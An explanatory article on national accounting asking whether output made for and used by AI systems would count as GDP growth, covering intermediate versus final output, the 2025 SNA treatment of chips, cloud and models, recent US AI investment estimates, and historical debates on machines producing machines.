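# Does output made for and used by AI systems count as economic growth?

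## What is economic growth, and when is it called explosive?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Governments mostly measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation. The people who wrote the rules for GDP had in mind an economy in which people used tools to produce things for other people. Economists and forecasters now also discuss a machine economy, in which AI systems and robots produce the output and use most of it. Some of them think AI could make output grow ten times faster than it does today. Whether all of that increase would count as economic growth depends partly on accounting rules and partly on what one uses the term for.

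Suppose a data centre sells $100 million of computing in a year, none of it to human consumers. One buyer is an AI-run firm (a company whose decisions AI systems make, whoever legally owns it) that designs chips. Another runs the robots that build chip factories. Many of the others are software agents that sell small services to one another. A year later, the data centre sells twice as much to the same customers. To measure how much the economy grew, a statistician would first ask whether the computing was used up in making other products or left behind something that lasts, rather than whether the customers are human.

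### Wheat, flour and bread

GDP is the value of all final output that a territory produces in a period. Final output means goods and services that people or governments consume, that add to the stock of assets, or that are exported. To calculate GDP, statisticians subtract intermediate inputs from total output. These are the goods and services that producers use up in making something else.

In the textbook example, a farmer grows wheat without buying anything and sells it to a miller for $100. The miller sells the flour to a baker for $180, and the baker sells the bread to households for $300. Each producer's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of its intermediate inputs.

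| Producer | Output | Intermediate inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Miller | $180 | $100 | $80 |
| Baker | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| Total | $580 | $280 | $300 |

Sales total $580, but all that remains at the end is the households' $300 worth of bread. The $580 includes the value of the wheat three times, first as wheat and then in the prices of the flour and the bread. Value added totals $300, the same as final output.

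Suppose the miller buys the farm, so that nobody sells wheat any more. Total sales fall to $480, while bread output is unchanged and GDP stays at $300. If the mill instead splits into a grinding company and a bagging company, total sales rise, again with no change in bread output. Total sales are therefore no use for tracking production, because they change whenever firms merge or split. This matters more for software agents than for millers, since agents can break one job into a thousand invoiced steps at almost no cost.

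Final output and total value added agree by construction. Peter van de Ven (2022), the lead editor of the current international accounting standard, sets out the identity in slides for a course on national accounts. For each product, total supply equals total demand:

P + M = C + I + E + IC

Here P is domestic production, M imports, C final consumption, I capital formation (new assets), E exports and IC intermediate consumption. Moving two terms across gives

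P − IC = C + I + E − M

The left side is value added and the right side is spending on final output, less the part that came from abroad. (Taxes and subsidies on products need an adjustment to make the two sides match in practice.)

Whether a product is intermediate or final depends on what happens to it during the year. A bag of flour is an intermediate input if the baker uses it up that year. It is final output if a household buys it to cook with, because statisticians do not count cooking for one's own family as production. It is also final output if it is still in the mill on 31 December. Suppose the baker buys only $150 of the flour and sells $250 of bread. Final output is then $250 of bread plus $30 of stored flour, or $280, which again equals the three producers' total value added ($100, $80 and $100). When the baker uses the stored flour the following year, statisticians record a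 change in inventories of minus $30.

A producer can also use up its own product without selling it. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the System of National Accounts 2025 (2025 SNA, the current international standard for compiling GDP), gives the example of a pottery that makes unglazed china and then glazes it. The unglazed china counts as output only if it has not yet been glazed when the accounting period ends. By the same rule, a data centre that runs its own agents on its own machines and immediately uses up the results has no separate output to report for that work, unless the work produces an asset.

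### Why a new machine counts

Final output consists of consumption, exports and capital formation. Households consume, as do governments and non-profit bodies on people's behalf, but accounting rules never count companies as consumers. Exports are final for the country that sells them. Capital formation is spending on assets that producers use for more than a year, plus additions to inventories.

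An oven counts as final output, as bread does, even though nobody eats it. Suppose the baker pays $50 for an oven that will last five years, and the builder who sells it buys no inputs. If the statistician treated the oven like flour, she would subtract its price from the baker's output, leaving him $70 of value added. The builder would have $50, and GDP would still be $300, the same as if nobody had built the oven. Yet at the end of the year the bakery still has an oven with most of its life left. Treating it as final output puts GDP at $350, which better describes what the economy made that year.

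The oven enters GDP in full in the year the builder finishes it, whether it later bakes bread for households, sits idle, or bakes parts for more ovens. The usual justification for valuing the oven is the bread it will bake, but the rule applies even if it never bakes any.

### Gross and net

GDP is called gross because it is measured without subtracting the wear on machines. Over the oven's five-year life, GDP in the example adds up to $1,550, with $350 in the first year and $300 in each of the other four. Households get $1,500 of bread in that time, and the oven is scrap at the end. The extra $50 is double counting, like counting both flour and the bread made from it, but over a longer period. Net domestic product deducts $10 of wear each year, which brings the five-year total down to $1,500.

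Net domestic product is GDP minus the value that assets lose through wear and obsolescence and, under the 2025 SNA, minus the depletion of natural resources such as oil fields. Together, these deductions can come to a tenth of GDP or more. The United Nations chapter argues that if value added is supposed to measure the value that production creates, it "ought to be measured net", since worn-out machines are a cost, just as a baker's flour is. Gross figures are still used because depreciation is hard to estimate, since no market transaction records it, and because using gross figures for policy is, in the chapter's words, "a longstanding tradition".

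The ISWGNA, the group of international agencies that oversees the standard, went further in its recommendations for the update. It wanted the change in the volume of net domestic product to be the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP. Hardly anyone quotes that measure, and the forecasters discussed below all use gross figures. The choice between net and gross matters more in an economy full of equipment that goes out of date in a few years than in one full of long-lasting assets such as bridges.

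### Real growth

If every price doubled overnight, GDP in dollars would double, but the economy would produce no more than before. Statisticians therefore split each change in value into a change in price and a change in volume, as the European Commission explains in its guidance, and count only the change in volume as real growth. Loaves and ovens have no common physical unit, so statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending.

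In the earlier example, the economy produced $300 of bread and $50 of ovens in a year. If bakers produce 2% more bread the next year and builders produce twice as many ovens, output at the old prices is $306 of bread and $100 of ovens. The total rises from $350 to $406, so real growth is correctly measured as 16%, even though households have only 2% more bread.

### What forecasters mean by explosive

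The best-known definition comes from Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the global counterpart of GDP. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a similar threshold, growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year, to define "transformative AI".

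Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) explains gross world product to readers without a background in economics as the number of people in the world times their average income, or as "the total amount of stuff" the world produces, with each thing weighted by its value. His examples are food, clothes, books, haircuts and doctors' appointments. People use all of these things, but his definition doesn't require that. Nor does growth have to be even across sectors, so long as the total grows ten times faster. He warns that explosive growth might not be a good outcome, depending on its effects on human welfare and the planet. His definition therefore concerns the size of the total, and he treats who benefits as a separate question.

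*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the threshold by requiring real gross world product in a year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster doesn't qualify. The paper was also unusually explicit about output, which it defined as "measured output figures produced by relevant statistical agencies", working under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies and taking new kinds of product into account. It set no condition on who uses the output. Whether output used by AI systems counts therefore depends, in effect, on the agencies' rules, including those for flour and ovens described above.

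Their models show what sort of economy they had in view. One has output depending on technology A and capital K, with AI systems as part of the capital:

Y = A × K^β

Output pays for more capital and for more research, and research gets harder as technology advances. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If r + β is greater than 1, a bigger economy grows at a faster rate than a smaller one, and output follows

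dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c > 1

On such a path, growth keeps accelerating, and output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth theorists often reserve "explosive" for this kind of path, whatever the growth rate in a given year. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for r from earlier research, so any β above 0.68 produces explosive growth in this sense. Y in these equations is a single product that can be used as either machines or consumption, and the equations don't include a term for who receives it.

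A second model of theirs assumes no technological progress and lets the economy build more AI workers. If an AI system that can replace one worker costs about $15,000, and the economy saves and invests a fifth of its output, output grows by more than 30% a year. The other four fifths is consumed, presumably by people, and in the steady state consumption grows as fast as output. The definition of explosive growth covers both this case, which nobody would hesitate to call growth, and the very different case of a data centre whose customers are all machines.

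In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a discussion of Davidson's report on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked, "Does grey goo count as GDP?" Grey goo is a hypothetical mass of tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves. Under the definition in the United Nations chapter, production has to take place under the control and responsibility of an institutional unit, meaning an entity, such as a household or a company, that can own assets, owe debts and make transactions in its own right. Fish farming therefore counts as production, but the growth of wild fish stocks in international waters does not. Grey goo that nobody owned would presumably not count either, though it would be harder to exclude goo that belonged to a registered company and had a market price.

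The 30% figure has remained in use. It is the threshold in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about the fifteen years after such AI arrives. A related Metaculus question uses Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 130% of the previous peak. Both questions refer to world GDP without mentioning who uses the output.

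Surveys of economists tend to ask for a growth rate, not whether growth will be explosive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public to forecast annual US real GDP growth up to 2030 and from 2045 to 2050, to be judged against official US data. The economists' median forecast was 2.5% for both periods. It rose to 3.5% for the later period when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. To catch likely typing mistakes, the researchers flagged any GDP growth forecast above 30%, which is where Davidson's definition of explosive growth begins.

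Their instructions contain the only condition in these definitions and questions that ties output itself to people. Respondents were to enter −100% if they thought the question would become invalid, "for example, if human economic activity ceases". A forecaster who expected machines to keep producing rapidly after all human economic activity had ended would therefore have had to report a total collapse. The wording doesn't specify whether people who consume but no longer work are still economically active.

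In August 2026 five people bet on how fast the US economy will grow. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. Otherwise the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. The odds of four to one imply a 20% chance of growth that fast. The threshold is half of Davidson's, and the bread and oven economy above would meet it if its population stayed constant.

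The bettors will settle the bet using official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP. Their terms specify that "per capita" counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. But the terms set no similar limit on output, so whatever the bureau records as final output will count, whoever uses it. If the bureau began to record purchases by AI systems as consumption, the bet would be decided on the higher figure unless one of the parties took the dispute to an arbiter.

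## How do national accounts classify the chips, power and services that AI uses today?

National accounts have no special category for products that AI systems use, so statisticians treat what a company buys for its AI systems like any other company purchase. The electricity that a data centre buys is an intermediate input, like a baker's flour. The data centre's chips are capital formation, like a baker's oven, and count towards GDP.

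The rule that companies are not consumers has one exception, for central banks. The United Nations' *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, treats central banks as consumers of the services they provide to the whole community. Other companies often buy the same things as households, such as electricity and food. These purchases are intermediate inputs, except for food that a company gives its employees as part of their pay, which counts as the employees' consumption.

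### Chips, cloud computing and models

Most of the 2025 SNA's rules for computing and AI are in a new chapter, the United Nations' *Digitalisation* (2025). The draft of that chapter defines cloud computing as computing, data storage and software that customers reach over a network and generally pay for by use. Customers mainly use it to produce other things, so it is mostly an intermediate input. After a reviewer complained that the draft did not mention AI services, the editors proposed adding "artificial intelligence computing services" to the services that rely on cloud computing, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

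The same chip can enter the accounts in several ways. If a company buys the chip, the purchase counts as that company's investment. If it rents the chip by the hour from a cloud provider, the rental is an intermediate input and the chip is the provider's investment. If it signs a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the risk of operating it, statisticians treat the company as the server's owner. They classify the contract as a financial lease, which is in effect a loan to buy the server. GDP includes the chip once in each case.

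Contract length also affects how national accounts classify software. A licence for more than a year is an asset, and for practical reasons so is a one-year licence that renews automatically. A shorter licence is an intermediate input. If one law firm pays for an AI program by the month and another takes out a two-year licence for the same program, only the two-year licence counts as investment.

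AI systems are a special type of software. The United Nations draft puts them in a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to publish a separate figure for AI within it. A robot with a built-in AI system still counts as equipment. A lab that trains a model and uses it for several years has produced an asset, just as it would by building a machine.

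Training data can be a separate asset, since its owner may use it for several purposes. If a lab assembles a database solely to train one model and can't use it again, statisticians may count its cost as part of the model's value instead. Companies mostly produce such data for their own use, so there is no sale price, and statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. They can value a model the same way.

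The draft suggests that statisticians should assume a long life for many AI programs, because the programs can improve with use. Statisticians don't record this improvement as investment, since its cost is probably small, but they can write off the program more slowly. This advice suits a fraud detector that a bank keeps for ten years better than a chatbot model that its developer replaces after a few months. Strictly, a model that its owner retires within a year isn't a fixed asset, and its training cost is an ordinary cost of the services it helped to produce. Where statisticians can't separate short-lived from long-lived data, the draft allows them to treat all of it as investment and assume a short average life. They could presumably do the same for models.

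### From electricity to legal advice

The same amount of computing can add different amounts to GDP, depending on what it is used for. Suppose a power company sells electricity worth 10 to a data centre. The data centre uses it to produce compute worth 40, which it sells to an AI lab. The lab adds work worth 20 to make an AI service worth 60. For simplicity, nobody imports anything, the power company buys no inputs, and the data centre bought its chips in earlier years.

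In case (a), a law firm buys the AI service, uses it to prepare advice and sells the advice to a household for 100. In case (b), the household buys the AI service directly for 60. In case (c), the lab uses the compute and its own work, worth 20, to train a model that it keeps for several years, and it doesn't sell a service.

| Value added by | (a) Law firm uses the service | (b) Household buys the service | (c) Lab trains a model |
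|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data centre | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| AI lab | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Law firm | 40 | – | – |
| **GDP** | **100** | **60** | **60** |
| Consumption | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Capital formation | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Sales in case (a) add up to 210, but only the advice is final output. In case (b) the AI service is final output, because a household consumes it. In case (c) nobody has consumed anything, but there is a new asset, which statisticians value at the 60 it cost to make.

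In case (a), revenue from AI can rise from zero to 60 without any growth in GDP. Suppose the law firm's own staff had done all the work the year before, and the firm had charged the same 100. That 100 was already in GDP, all of it as the law firm's value added. When the firm starts to buy the AI service, 60 of that value added moves to the lab and its suppliers, and GDP stays at 100. GDP grows only if the firm sells more or better advice, or if the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

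In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) give real examples of these cases. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption, while a company's subscription for its employees is an intermediate input. When OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, the compute is part of an investment in research and development, provided that OpenAI records it that way in its books. The 2025 SNA classifies AI systems as software instead, but both are types of investment, so the model is final output either way. A foreign company that uses a Google data centre in the United States is buying a US export.

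As far as Carpinelli and colleagues know, no statistics show how computing services divide between final and intermediate uses. Without such statistics, no one can say how much AI revenue in the US economy as a whole resembles case (a) rather than the other two.

### AI investment in recent US growth

AI's clearest effect on recorded US growth so far has come through investment. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4% and software spending by 9.6%.

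Much of that equipment came from abroad. If a US data centre buys a $3 million rack of chips from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million. GDP includes investment and subtracts imports, so the two cancel and US GDP does not change. Statisticians subtract imports to remove foreign production already counted under investment, not because imports hurt the economy. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including $3 million for the rack and the rest for land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling. If the whole rack comes from abroad, at most a third of the spending adds to US GDP.

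Estimates for 2025 varied widely, partly for this reason. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, without subtracting imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" in 2025, as Gizmodo reported. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter before they subtracted imports, and about 0.3 points afterwards. Net of imports, it made up around a fifth of growth over the first nine months.

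Estimates now exist for each of the first three quarters of 2026. For the first quarter, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusts the total for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the result as 0.73 percentage points of 2.1% growth, with net imports subtracting 0.45 points. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reports it as 0.63 points of 1.6% growth, presumably from a different release of the GDP data. On either figure, AI investment accounted for 35 to 40% of growth.

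In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, the ING economist James Knightley finds that computers and software made up 44% of US growth over the year to the second quarter, or 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. He rounds this down to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

In the most recent estimate, which uses revised third-quarter figures, the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026).

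| Period in 2026 | Estimate by | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Soto and colleagues | about 1.2 points of 2.1% growth | 0.73 points |
| Year to second quarter | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter | Econbrowser | about the same as the import deduction | about zero |

The near-zero figure for the third quarter may be too low. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off US growth in that quarter. It links the rise in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due to start on 4 December. Some of the chips that companies bought early may still have been in warehouses at the end of September. Those chips would count in imports and inventories, which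 cancel out in GDP, but not yet in computer investment. Subtracting chip imports from computer investment would therefore make AI's contribution look too small. In line with this, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributes the main change from the previous quarter to inventories.

All these estimates are rough, because the US accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues point out that computer investment includes ordinary office computers, and that new power facilities also serve factories. They leave out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres, because the category also covers mobile phone and broadcasting equipment. The accounts may also understate what AI adds to US GDP, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, and statisticians may not record all of its income from the designs as US exports.

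The estimates also measure increases in spending. If companies bought the same $500 billion of AI equipment every year, that spending would count toward GDP each year but add nothing to growth. Because companies have to replace the equipment often, Carpinelli and colleagues expect the long-run effect on net income to be much smaller than the effect on gross income.

They also think that services from data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. By their figures, a rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run, so a fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year. But that rent adds directly to GDP only if the services go to final users. They assume that a large share of the services do, reasoning that few companies outside the AI industry had adopted AI. If most buyers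 are instead businesses that use up the computing to make other products, as the United Nations draft describes for cloud computing in general, the rent is mainly a cost of those products, as in case (a). GDP then rises only if the buyers produce more with the computing.

### Free chatbots

Most people who use chatbots probably pay nothing for them. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that more than a billion people worldwide were using generative AI by the end of 2025. Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2 to 3% of American households pay for it, typically $20 to $30 a month.

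If the lab in case (b) gave the household the same service for free, it would still buy 40 of compute but would sell nothing. Statisticians value a company's output at what it sells for, so the lab's value added would be minus 40. This would cancel out the 10 from the power company and the 30 from the data centre, and the whole chain would add nothing to GDP.

If the lab sells 60 of advertising alongside the free service, its value added goes back to 20. But advertising is an intermediate input for the company that buys it, so the chain adds to GDP only to the extent that the advertiser sells more of its own products or charges more for them. GDP still excludes the value users get from the chatbot.

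The United Nations draft doesn't treat users' data as a payment, because agreeing to the collection of one's data isn't production. If the lab gathers users' conversations to add to a data asset, however, the cost of collecting them counts as an investment. The draft also describes an extended account that countries could use to publish a value for free services from digital platforms alongside their main accounts.

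### AI work that nobody sells

The work AI does inside a company is less of a problem for GDP, because the price of what the company sells often includes the value of that work. If the law firm in case (a) ran its own model on its own machines, GDP would still be 100, just as it stayed the same when the miller bought the farm. The only difference would be that statisticians could no longer tell how much AI had contributed.

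Soto and colleagues warn of this, since AI's contribution may be spread across all the sectors that use it as an input. The detailed studies they list on measuring AI's effect on growth include Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count* (2025) and Korinek and McKelvey's paper calculating "AI GDP", the value the AI sector would create if it were a separate country.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, thinks official statistics miss far more. Its *AI Dark Output* uses the term "dark output" for economic value that AI creates but that these statistics miss or badly distort. Some of it comes from work that people used to do and AI now does for much less money. The rest comes from new work that nobody would have paid a person to do, which the firm expects to be the larger part in the long run.

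One of its examples is a company that used to buy a $10,000 human resources service and now does the same work itself with $10 of AI computing. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990. That is a mistake, because the service was an intermediate input. The former supplier loses $10,000 of sales and the AI provider gains $10. The company's own value added rises by $9,990, since its costs have fallen and its sales have not, so GDP is unchanged. Nominal GDP would fall if the company passed the saving on to its customers, but real GDP would not, as long as statisticians recorded the lower prices.

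National accounts may well miss the extra output when AI makes a service cheaper, particularly a service that households buy. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a basic will, which fell in price from $400 to $150 over 30 years and which AI can now draft for about 50 cents. Statisticians estimate the quantity of legal services by dividing spending by a price index built from what lawyers charge. When AI takes over the simplest documents, lawyers are left with the more expensive work, and their average price can go up. A household that pays 50 cents for its will then appears to have bought almost no legal services. Soto and colleagues also acknowledge that falling prices can distort estimates of a service's output when statisticians infer it from revenue.

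Even then, GDP need not shrink. The household can spend the $149.50 it saved on something else, which does count, and the lawyer has time for other work. But real GDP omits the gain. The household now has a will and the other purchase, but the statistics show only the other purchase and 50 cents of AI. So this part of the argument holds up as a claim that official figures understate growth in services for people.

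The argument about new work is weaker. SemiAnalysis describes literature reviews whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2, so people commission one before every project or even before an interview. These extra reviews shouldn't be valued at $2,000 each, because buyers didn't think they were worth that price. If a company's reviews lead to better products, their value should appear in what the company sells, as long as statisticians adjust properly for quality. If the reviews don't improve anything people use, it is hard to say what output is missing from the accounts.

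No one has measured how much dark output there is. SemiAnalysis's figure of about $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could credibly take over, based mainly on what companies say about their own use of AI. The firm says that the figure represents exposed labour rather than missing output, and that most of its evidence suggests AI is helping workers rather than replacing them.

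The gap is more serious for companies that use AI to make assets for themselves. In case (c), the model counted as 60 of capital formation because it cost 60 to train. If the lab could train an equally good model the next year for 6, recorded investment would fall by 90% in dollars. Statisticians would need a price index for models that also fell by 90% to show that real investment had stayed the same, but they cannot observe a market price for a model that nobody sells.

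The same applies to software that companies write for their own use. SemiAnalysis notes that computing and mathematics accounted for 37% of AI use in figures that Anthropic published in March 2026, yet US software investment had not risen above its earlier trend. This may be because cheaper programming lowers the recorded value of each in-house program, or because much of the extra code had little value.

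## Can recorded output grow explosively when people buy little of it?

Recorded output can grow explosively while people buy little of it, because GDP counts new machines as final output, just as it counts a baker's new oven. If machines build more machines, and those build still more, each year's new machines count toward GDP even if none of them ever makes anything for a person.

### Machines that make machines

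Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, owned by people who do no work. Each machine makes one unit of output a year, which can be either a new machine or something for people to consume, and 20% of the machines wear out each year. People consume 10 units in the first year, and their consumption then grows by 2% a year. They keep the rest of the output as new machines.

In the first year the machines make 100 units. People consume 10, the owners add 90 machines and 20 old ones wear out, so the second year begins with 170 machines.

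| Year | Machines at start (and GDP) | Human consumption | New machines | Machines worn out | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 170 | 10.2 | 159.8 | 34 | 70% |
| 3 | 295.8 | 10.4 | 285.4 | 59.2 | 74% |
| 4 | 522.0 | 10.6 | 511.4 | 104.4 | 76% |

By the fourth year, human consumption has fallen from 10% of GDP to 2%. Weighting each good's growth by its share of spending gives the same total growth of 70%. In the first year, consumption is 10% of spending and grows by 2%, contributing 0.2 percentage points. New machines are the other 90% and grow by 77.6%, contributing 69.8 points.

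Net domestic product grows just as fast as GDP in this example because wear is always a fifth of GDP. The net figures for the first three years are 80, 136 and 236.6. Deducting wear removes the machines that only replace old ones, but most of the new machines add to the stock.

The general formula for growth in such an economy is

growth rate = s × a − d

Here s is the saving rate (the share of output that becomes new machines), a is yearly output per machine, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. The formula comes from a standard equation for the stock of capital, which Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also use:

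machines next year = (1 − d) × machines this year + new machines

Each existing machine adds s × a new ones, so the stock grows at a rate of s × a − d. Output grows at the same rate as long as output per machine stays constant. In the first year of the example, that rate is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2, or 70%. As consumption shrinks relative to output, the saving rate approaches 1 and the growth rate approaches 80%. The growth rate therefore levels off far above Davidson's threshold of 30% a year. In other models, by contrast, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

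GDP can grow this fast even if people consume much more. Consumption grows slowly in the table because the owners chose to turn so much of the output into machines. If they turned only half of it into machines, GDP would still grow by 30% a year, and people would consume 50 units in the first year instead of 10. Their consumption would then grow by 30% a year as well.

### Limits of the example

Growth is so fast in the example mainly because each machine produces its own value in a year. Capital as a whole produces much less relative to its value today. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas uses an illustrative present-day economy with a capital stock worth three years of output and investment of 15% of output. These figures imply that 5% of the stock wears out each year. If that economy saved everything and its people consumed nothing, the formula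 would give growth of 33% minus 5%, or about 28%, which is just short of explosive.

AI equipment now earns more than that. A fully used rack pays for itself in about a year, according to figures from Carpinelli and colleagues. But returns that high presumably reflect a shortage of racks, which would soon end if the economy doubled its racks every year.

The example also holds prices constant. If machines became much cheaper relative to the things people consume, their share of spending could fall, and so would their weight in real growth. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the economist Philip Trammell described a case in which one robot can turn into 100 within a year while the price of robots falls very fast. The return is 10,000% measured in robots, but may be quite ordinary measured in what the robots could be exchanged for. Trammell also has wider doubts about real GDP. In *GDP and prosperity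 across technology paths* (2026), he writes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in GDP without one in prosperity, or the reverse.

Lastly, the machines never run short of ore, land or electricity. After ten years the economy would have more than 300 times as many machines as it began with, while people would consume 22% more. In a real economy, each new machine would probably cost more to build or produce less long before that. Growth would then slow, whether or not people were buying the output.

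### Machines that wear out within a year

Someone might object that these machines are intermediate inputs, like flour, rather than capital, because they build other machines and fall apart within months. If such machines accounted for most of the growth, one might expect it to disappear once statisticians subtracted them.

Output can still grow quickly when machines wear out within a year. Suppose each of 100 machines makes 2 units before it wears out, and people consume 10 units in the first year and 10.2 in the second. The first year's output is 200 units, which leaves 190 to serve as machines in the second year. Those machines make 380 units.

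| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 200 | 380 | 90% |
| Machines used up | 100 | 190 | 90% |
| GDP if machines are capital | 200 | 380 | 90% |
| GDP if machines are inputs | 100 | 190 | 90% |

If the machines are capital, first-year GDP is 200, made up of 10 units of consumption and 190 new machines. If they are inputs, statisticians subtract the 100 machines used up in production, which leaves a GDP of 100. That includes 90 machines, because the stock has grown from 100 to 190 and statisticians count the increase as an addition to inventories. Net domestic product is 100 either way.

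So the classification halves the level of GDP without changing its growth rate. It would change the growth rate if the share of output used for replacement changed from year to year. Suppose that in one year 100 short-lived machines make 110 units, of which people consume 10 and 100 replace worn-out machines. The next year, the machines wear out twice as often. They make 210 units, people still consume 10, and the year again ends with 100 machines. Total output has grown by 91%, but GDP is 10 in both years because the replacement machines all count as inputs.

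Software agents that sell small services to one another and use them up immediately are a similar case. Their sales could double every month without adding to GDP.

GDP can exaggerate growth when machines last only a little longer than a year, because it includes the machines made to replace worn-out ones. Suppose 100 machines last five years each and together make 30 units a year. People consume 10 of these, and 20 replace worn-out machines. The owners then switch to 100 machines that still cost one unit each but work twice as fast and last two years. Output rises to 60 units, of which 50 replace worn-out machines. GDP has doubled, although people consume no more than before and there are no more machines. Net domestic product is 10 in both cases. GDP could exaggerate growth in this way if the working lives of AI chips became shorter.

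### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Economists were debating this kind of economy more than a century ago. From 1894 on, Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued that capitalist production creates its own market. He claimed that as long as industries expand in the right proportions to one another, demand for machines and fuel can replace demand for consumer goods, so total demand can rise even while human consumption falls.

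He took this to its extreme in a passage that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* to attack it. In the passage, machines replace every worker but one, who keeps all the machines running. If the owners also limit their own consumption, industry produces coal and iron to produce more coal and iron the following year, until the minerals run out.

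Tugan-Baranovsky had no statistics showing that any economy worked like this. His evidence was a version of Karl Marx's table of how industries that make machines and industries that make consumer goods supply one another. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg objected that he had mistaken an arithmetic exercise for proof about the real world. She wrote that growth in such a table can go on forever, as long as the ink and paper last. *The End of Russian Legalist Marxism*, the next chapter of her book, adds that he took the table for a solution when it only stated the problem.

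Her objection applies equally to the 100 machines above. The example shows what statisticians would record if owners kept building machines, but it doesn't explain why they would.

Karl Kautsky, another Marxist critic, thought that looking only at old industrial countries had misled Tugan-Baranovsky. In a passage that Luxemburg quotes, he points out that hundreds of companies may share in making a single shirt. Some grow the cotton, while others make the rails, steam engines and railway trucks used to carry it to port. A country that specialises in engines can increase its output of engines much faster than its output of shirts. Its engine production may then seem no longer to depend on consumers, because the shirts are sewn in other countries.

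Kautsky was describing how supply chains normally end, and he was probably right about the economies of his day. The same mistake is possible with AI, because much of today's spending on data centres looks like machines serving machines even though many of the companies that rent the machines sell things to people. But Kautsky's argument doesn't show that every supply chain has to end with a person.

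Luxemburg also denied that an economy must be neglecting people if machines make up a growing share of its output. As technology improves, workers spend more time making equipment and less making finished goods. She expected this shift to go even faster under socialism, where the whole purpose of production would be to meet human needs. The table of 100 machines illustrates her point. If the owners built only enough machines in the fourth year to replace the old ones, people could consume about 418 units that year instead of 10.6. GDP statistics for the first three years would be the same whether or not the owners planned this.

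Bukharin objected, more practically, that more machines need more coal and lubricating oil, so mines and refineries have to hire workers, who buy food and clothes. In 1925 this was a good reason to expect consumption to grow along with machinery, but the argument fails if robots do the mining and refining.

He also considered the case in which coal and iron serve only to produce coal and iron. This would matter no more to the economy, he wrote, than ordering the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day. He was judging whether such output is worth having, not whether statisticians would record it. They would record additions to the stock of coal and iron, but would ignore the spitting unless someone paid for it.

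### Von Neumann's growth model

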